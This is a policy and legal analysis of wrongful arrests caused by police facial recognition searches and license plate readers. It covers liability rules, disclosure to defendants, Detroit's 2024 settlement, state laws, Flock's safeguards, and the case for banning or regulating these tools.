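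Dillon's list of defendants follows from these rules. He is suing the investigator and the Jacksonville sergeant as individuals, the city of Jacksonville Beach, and the sheriff "in his official capacity", which means the claim is really against the sheriff's office. According to the ACLU's amended complaint, he also wants a permanent court order governing the agencies' future conduct, which may be the hardest thing to win. The Supreme Court requires anyone seeking such an order to show a real threat of suffering the same wrong again, and the agencies can argue that it is unlikely to happen to Dillon again.

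In the Reno case, Judge Miranda Du found Jager immune under these rules for the arrest itself but let Jason Killinger's other claims against him proceed. Jager's immunity does not necessarily protect the city. An arrest can violate the Constitution even if the officer could not have been expected to know it, and the city is then liable for any part it played.

The claim against the city now depends on how it trained its officers. The test comes from *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), in which a woman fell ill in police custody and officers did not call for medical help. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable for poor training only if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights and the poor training caused the harm. A plaintiff usually proves indifference by showing that the city ignored a pattern of similar violations. Occasionally the need for training is so obvious that no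 pattern is necessary. The Court's example was giving officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot.

Killinger's evidence on causation is good, because Jager has testified that he followed department custom and would decide differently after his later training. Deliberate indifference is harder to prove. Killinger's lawyer alleges thousands of similar arrests, but these would have warned the city of a problem only if some of them were mistaken and the officers' superiors knew.

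Killinger could instead argue that the need for training was obvious. Detroit's mistaken arrests had been national news since 2020, and Woodruff had sued weeks before Killinger's arrest in September 2023. Since *Canton*, however, the Supreme Court has been strict about what counts as notice, and it generally looks for violations by the city's own employees. Reno can also argue that an officer doesn't need facial recognition training to notice that two driver's licenses list different heights. That is a good argument for the city, but an awkward one, because it puts the blame back on an officer whom the judge has found immune.

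Cities usually cover judgments against their officers, so taxpayers tend to pay whether the officer or the city is held liable. But if the officer is immune and the city had no policy or custom behind the mistake, the person suing recovers nothing from either, even if the arrest was unconstitutional.

### Whether the defense has to be told

Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to give the defense any evidence that is favorable to the accused and important enough to affect the outcome. Whether a face search falls under that duty depends on the state and the judge.

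New Jersey has the fullest ruling in favor of disclosure. After an armed robbery in 2019, detectives sent a surveillance still to the state's intelligence center, which found no match. They then sent it to the New York police, where an examiner identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him from photo lineups. Arteaga asked for the name of the software, its error rates, the candidate list, the examiner's qualifications and any edits to the picture, among other things. The trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) an appeals court reversed and ordered the state to hand over the material.

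The judges reasoned that Arteaga needed information about the facial recognition search to test how police had identified him and to challenge the witnesses, whose identifications depended on it. A candidate list can also point to another suspect. In Robert Williams's case, the software ranked eight people above him, which a jury would surely want to know.

A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Lynch v. State* (2018), a case from Jacksonville, whose sheriff's office later ran the search for Dillon. Undercover officers had bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man and photographed him with a phone. An analyst's face search led police to Willie Lynch, and the defense did not get the photographs of the other candidates. The court upheld the conviction because Lynch could not show that having those photographs would probably have changed the verdict. The jurors had seen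 the officers' photographs and could compare them with Lynch in the courtroom.

That reasoning has some force when the picture is clear and the officers met the seller in person. But it requires a defendant to prove what is in documents he hasn't seen, and it relies on jurors to match unfamiliar faces, which even passport officers do badly.

Prosecutors also argue more broadly that a search used only to produce a lead is not evidence at trial, just as an anonymous tip is not, and that jurors should decide the case on the witnesses and records presented to them. This is sound when police later found the stolen goods in the suspect's garage, because the goods prove the same thing however police came to look there. It fails when the later evidence is a lineup, because the reason the suspect was in it affects how much weight the witness's choice deserves.

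Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*, which takes the defense's side, describes how police can leave a software search out of the case file. A report may state that officers identified a vehicle "upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation", which is true but doesn't mention the software. The defense lawyer then sees only what police found after the search. The article suggests that police and prosecutors omit the search because a judge who knew of it might question the identification. Habit could also explain much of this, since officers rarely describe how they got every lead.

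A right to disclosure helps only defendants who know to ask for it. The Washington Post found that authorities routinely do not disclose facial recognition searches, based on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states, according to the ACLU's brief. *Brady* is also mainly a protection at trial, and most criminal cases end in a plea. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not turn over material for challenging witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty. A man in jail who is offered a deal in his second week may therefore have to decide before anyone is required to tell him that the witness against him chose from a lineup that facial recognition had helped to fill.

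## Which safeguards exist and whether they work

Disclosure to the defense can help only after an arrest, but other safeguards apply earlier, to the search, the lineup, the warrant application or the traffic stop. The table applies these safeguards to known cases and assumes that officers would have followed them, though several officers did not.

| Safeguard | Would probably have stopped | Would have missed |
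|---|---|---|
| Face searches only for violent crimes | Randal Reid, Angela Lipps, Jalil Richardson | Christopher Gatlin, Porcha Woodruff |
| Search results are leads only | Reid, Alain Vizcay Osorio | Woodruff, because police could point to a lineup |
| No lineup without independent evidence | Woodruff, Gatlin, Robert Dillon | Reid, Osorio, Lipps |
| Full account of the search in the warrant application | Reid, Osorio | Lipps, because detectives misunderstood the search |
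| Disclosure to the defense | Nobody's arrest, but some long detentions | |
| Reading the plate and calling dispatch before a stop | Brandon Upchurch, Kimberly Yadon | Amber Newell |
| Prompt removal of wrong or old hot list entries | Newell, Kyle Dausman | Upchurch |

### Limits on when police may search

In 2019 Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. In at least seven of the eighteen known wrongful arrests nationwide, police were investigating theft, bank fraud or check fraud, so a limit like Detroit's would have ruled out the face searches. Three of those seven people were among the four who spent the longest in jail.

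The limit can make some check fraud cases harder to solve, because a bank camera often gets a close, well-lit picture of someone passing a bad check, and police may have little else to go on. The limit also has to cover results that come from outside the department. Fargo's detectives got Lipps's name from West Fargo, and a bank's investigator gave Kimberlee Williams's name to police in Maryland. A rule that covered only a department's own searches would not have stopped either identification.

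### The lead-only rule

Most departments rely on a warning that a search result is only a lead. The ACLU notes that the International Association of Chiefs of Police describes a result as "a strong clue, and nothing more".

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024. According to his complaint, as summarized by ID Tech, department policy did not let a face match alone establish a suspect's identity. He alleges that the detective relied on one anyway, and a federal judge has let his suit proceed. At least five more of the eighteen known arrests happened despite similar warnings: Robert Williams's and Woodruff's in Detroit, Gatlin's in St. Louis, Dillon's in Florida and Reid's on a Louisiana warrant. In Reid's case, the agency had acknowledged in its contract with Clearview AI that officers "must conduct further research" to verify identities. In an Indiana case, police got an arrest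 warrant by stating that a detective had used Clearview "to positively identify the female suspect", and the ACLU says they did nothing more to confirm the identification.

The rule doesn't define further investigation, so a lineup or a glance at a driver's license photo can count. Usually nobody outside the case has to confirm that the extra step was real investigation. The ACLU lists several possible reasons why officers ignore the warning, including trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases and a lack of consequences, but says it does not know which matters most. Training would help with the first two but do little about the others.

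Whatever its unseen successes, these failures show that the rule is too weak to be the main protection.

### Detroit after the Williams settlement

In June 2024 Detroit settled the lawsuit over Robert Williams's arrest with an agreement that replaced the general warning with specific duties. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) gives the main terms:

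- Police may not hold a lineup based only on a face search. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- A search result plus a lineup identification is never enough to seek an arrest warrant. The detective has to document other steps that establish probable cause, and two supervisors have to sign off.
- Witnesses see the lineup photographs one at a time, state how confident they are, and may not learn that software named anyone. The lineup may not use the photograph that the search returned.
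- Investigators and analysts record the quality of the probe image, and how many other photographs of the same person were in the gallery but did not come up.
- If prosecutors charge anyone in the case, police have to give them those records.
- Police have to train all officers in the new rules and audit every case since 2017 in which a face search helped to obtain an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, they have to tell the prosecutor.
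- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The limits on lineups and warrants would have stopped all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests, because in each case police had only a match and a lineup. Some of the other terms are weaker. Woodruff's lineup already used a different photograph from the one the search returned, and the victim still picked her. Students in the Notre Dame experiment saw photographs one at a time and still picked lookalikes. The restaurant manager who identified Dillon was completely confident.

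A record of a candidate's other photographs in the gallery helps investigators judge a match. A state's license files may hold five or six pictures of the same adult. If that adult is the culprit, a good search should return several of them, so a single hit from an old license suggests a different person who merely looks like the culprit in that picture.

Supervisor sign-offs have a mixed record. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Detroit police said they wrote a policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's case. Woodruff was arrested later, in 2023. Sign-offs work better when supervisors have a definite standard to apply, as the settlement now provides.

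Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, which the department told BridgeDetroit was 91 percent fewer than in 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023, and there were 28 in 2024. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules it adopted in August 2024, but these can explain only part of it. At the 2023 pace, police would have run nearly 60 searches by the end of July 2024, twice as many as they ran all year. The decline therefore probably began before the rules changed, after Woodruff's case became public. In August 2023 the police chief, James White, announced new policies and said officers needed other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to Insurance Journal (2024).

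The searches also produce leads less often. Sixty percent of the 115 requests in 2020 resulted in a possible match, compared with one of the nine searches in 2025. Analysts may now reject weak candidates that they would once have sent to detectives, or detectives may now use the software only when the pictures are bad. Detroit police can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, which the department says it includes in its monthly reports. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their count to check this, and was told the records would cost $1,000.

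As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known wrongful arrests from face searches in Detroit after the settlement. Shortly before the settlement, on January 23, 2024, officers arrested LaDonna Crutchfield over a non-fatal shooting. She blames facial recognition, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman’s arrest in Detroit* (2025). The department admits that the arrest was false but denies using facial recognition, according to WXYZ's *DPD denies use of facial recognition as woman sues department*.

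The lack of new cases is weak evidence that the lineup and warrant rules work, because police have had few occasions to use them. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests come to roughly one for every 170 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to an expected 0.2 wrongful arrests even without the new rules. So far, the drop in searches is the only protection visible in the data.

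The audit could provide much more information about the earlier years. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but did not immediately provide a summary. It also said it had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest or conviction.

### Telling the judge and the defense

The warrant application in Reid's case did not mention the face search, but the one in Dillon's case did and the judge still signed the warrant. A useful disclosure would include the facts that weaken a match, such as how many candidates the software returned, how poor the picture was and how far away the suspect lives. Detroit's new forms record some of this, but the ACLU's summary lists no requirement that police show them to the judge.

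Michigan Public reported that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defense lawyers about a search. In the ACLU's more cautious summary, police must give the forms to the prosecutor, and the defense "may" then get them. The county prosecutor was not a party to the lawsuit, which probably explains the difference.

A rule requiring that the defense be told early when a case began with a face search could still shorten a detention, because a lawyer who knows this in the first week will look for an alibi and question the lineup.

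### State laws

At least 15 states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. The laws in Maine, Montana and Maryland apply to different steps in that use.

Maine's 2021 law bans most government use. Police can request a search only for a serious crime, and they need probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed it. A match alone does not give them probable cause for an arrest. Montana has required a warrant for most searches since 2023. Maryland's 2024 law allows searches for a list of mostly serious crimes, and a result can support probable cause only alongside other, independently obtained evidence. The state also has to tell the defense about the search. (BridgeDetroit says Maryland requires a warrant to use the technology, but the law as passed in 2024 did not.)

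Montana's warrant requirement protects privacy more than it protects people who resemble a suspect. The judge decides whether police have a good reason to run a search before it has produced any match, so the judge can't catch a false one. Police had a good reason to search in Woodruff's and Gatlin's cases, which involved a carjacking and a beating.

Maryland's requirement comes at a better point. If it had been in force in 2021, and the judges had known that three counties were relying on one search, it should have blocked the warrants for Kimberlee Williams. Its effect depends heavily on what courts accept as "independently obtained". If they count a witness's pick from a lineup built around the match, the law has the same gap as Detroit's old policy. Indiana's new law addresses that gap because a face match alone no longer justifies putting someone in a lineup there.

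A New Jersey court ruling gave one defendant details of the search that identified him. A state legislative committee has also advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, and lawmakers were still considering it in November 2026, according to ID Tech.

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically limited police face searches or plate readers. The most drastic proposal came in May, when Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat, sought to amend a highway bill to ban plate readers for everything except collecting tolls. More than 40 groups supported the amendment, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that was one of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) describes other proposals in the current Congress.

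### Flock's new rules

In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, published on August 13, 2026, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced that the company had cut the default period for keeping plate readings from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current period. By the end of the year, every police search will need a case code, except in emergencies, and every department will have to use software that flags unusual searches. Flock will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them. Cities can also limit outside agencies to searches for particular offenses.

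These rules mainly target officers who use the cameras for private purposes. A Washington Post investigation found that more than 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents. Many involved stalking or other personal searches, and a smaller number were wrongful stops.

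Case codes and lockouts would not have protected most of the innocent drivers. The sergeant who accused Chrisanna Elser was investigating a real theft, so he would have had a code to enter. Newell's stop began with an alert, which involves no search.

It is unclear how well these controls work even against misuse. In Norfolk, Virginia, the institute found that three vague entries ("cj," "stolen" and "inv") made up nearly a third of the reasons given for 230,000 searches, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Chad Marlow of the ACLU argues that Flock's auditing tool needs an independent test before anyone can tell whether it works. Watford, a reporter for Stateline, reports that Flock has replaced the free-text field with a list of approved reasons. This makes nonsense entries harder, but officers can still choose a false reason.

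Shorter retention is the biggest gain for privacy, but it can also destroy evidence that an innocent person needs. Two months after the crime, the investigator in Dillon's case asked for readings of his vehicles and found none near the restaurant. Under a seven-day limit, those records would already have been deleted. Flock's new Evidence Mode lets detectives preserve readings for an investigation, but a suspect who doesn't yet know about the accusation can't ask them to.

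Langley also defended the accuracy of the alerts, writing that the system matches the issuing state as well as the plate, never sends officers a low-confidence reading, and produces fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Matching the state would have prevented the stop in Aurora, Colorado, over a Montana plate. But the alert that led to Yadon's stop, six weeks after the announcement, had a wrong character.

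The error figure of nine per million alerts is hard to reconcile with what departments have found. At that rate, it would take about 18 million alerts to produce the 161 mistaken ones in the Los Angeles inspector general's two-month review, and the department's cameras tracked only 5,911 different plates in that time. Some of those cameras came from other companies, and Flock may reasonably not count a police force's outdated entry as its own error, but a driver stopped at gunpoint is in the same danger either way.

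None of the announced changes gives drivers a way to correct a hot list entry or makes old entries lapse. Expiry dates would be a simple way to clear old entries. If Milwaukee's alert had needed renewing every 24 hours, it would probably have lapsed before Brookfield police stopped Newell. But a busy detective may forget to renew an alert for a car that police still want. Dausman needed a different remedy, an agency with the power to delete an entry that several other agencies were using.

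### The Senate hearing and the canceled contracts

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on Flock on September 23, 2026, members of both parties voiced concern. Langley declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Lindsey Isaacs, whom Florida authorities had wrongly jailed for 13 days, testified. Flock told CNN that her case "appears to have been the result of human errors in judgment unrelated to Flock", according to Slashdot's *Flock Blamed for Wrongful 13-Day Imprisonment and a Police Stalking Incident* (2026).

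Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that the subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, criticized the makers of plate readers for relying on police departments to police themselves. That criticism applies to mistakes as well as misuse. Flock leaves it to an officer to confirm each alert, and in Los Angeles, officers often skipped that step even though department policy requires it.

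Diaz (2026) reports in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that dozens of cities have canceled their contracts. Most of the reasons they gave concern control of the data.

| Place | What it did | Reason given or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Park, Illinois | Ended its contract in August 2025 | Its oversight board found no evidence that the readers had played a meaningful role in solving a crime |
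| Mountain View, California | Voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract | Unauthorized access to its data |
| Los Angeles police | Did not renew in 2026 | Data privacy |
| Chandler, Arizona | Dropped 40 cameras in August 2026 | A routine audit found use of the system that police work could not explain |
| Reno, Nevada | Moved to Axon in October 2026 | Wanted city control of data, privacy limits and automatic audit trails |

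*Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) describes Mountain View's decision and contrasts it with that of Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept its cameras. *Los Angeles law enforcement will stop using Flock cameras* (Washenko, 2026) reports the Los Angeles decision, and *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (City of Chandler, 2026) reports Chandler's.

Changing suppliers does little for a driver whose plate is wrongly on a hot list. *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026) reports that Reno's council voted 5 to 2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers. The city's requirements for a new supplier, reported in *Reno is latest city in Nevada to end contract with Flock Safety* (Aldrete, 2026), would help it find out who searched for what. Privacy experts told NPR that Flock's competitors are no better.

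### Ban or regulate

The ACLU wants strong bans on police use of face searches. By 2024 more than 20 jurisdictions, including Boston, Pittsburgh and San Francisco, had barred police from using them. The best evidence for a ban is that officers in one city after another broke the lead-only rule or satisfied it with a lineup. Detroit's results also support a ban, because a large city that runs nine searches and gets one lead in a year under careful rules would lose little by giving up the searches. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer in Michigan, told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero".

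Supporters of facial recognition can cite the same results. Detroit kept using the software for murders, assaults and robberies, and no new wrongful arrest has come to light. A single lead in a murder case may justify nine searches. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations longer and more expensive. That is plausible, and tired examiners comparing many photographs would also make mistakes.

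Supporters also say facial recognition may reduce killings. Two researchers affiliated with Georgia State University wrote in The Washington Post that homicide rates have fallen significantly in places where police use it, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. If the software caused even a small part of that decline, that benefit would outweigh many mistaken arrests. But the comparison has the same weakness as the study of arrests in 1,136 cities, because cities that buy the software may differ in other ways. Detroit's three murder searches in 2025 are also too few to have moved its homicide rate much.

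Flock says its license plate readers helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. Nobody outside the company has shown how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Oak Park's finding casts doubt on Flock's claim, but a small suburb is a poor guide to a city with thousands of car thefts.

A ban on face searches is easier to enforce than a rule about how much corroboration is enough, because any search violates it. Even with bans in place, neighboring agencies ran searches for police in San Francisco and Austin. Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, reported that Milwaukee police no longer use the technology but cases that involved it are still in the courts. A ban on police searches would not have helped Jason Killinger, because a casino ran the software.
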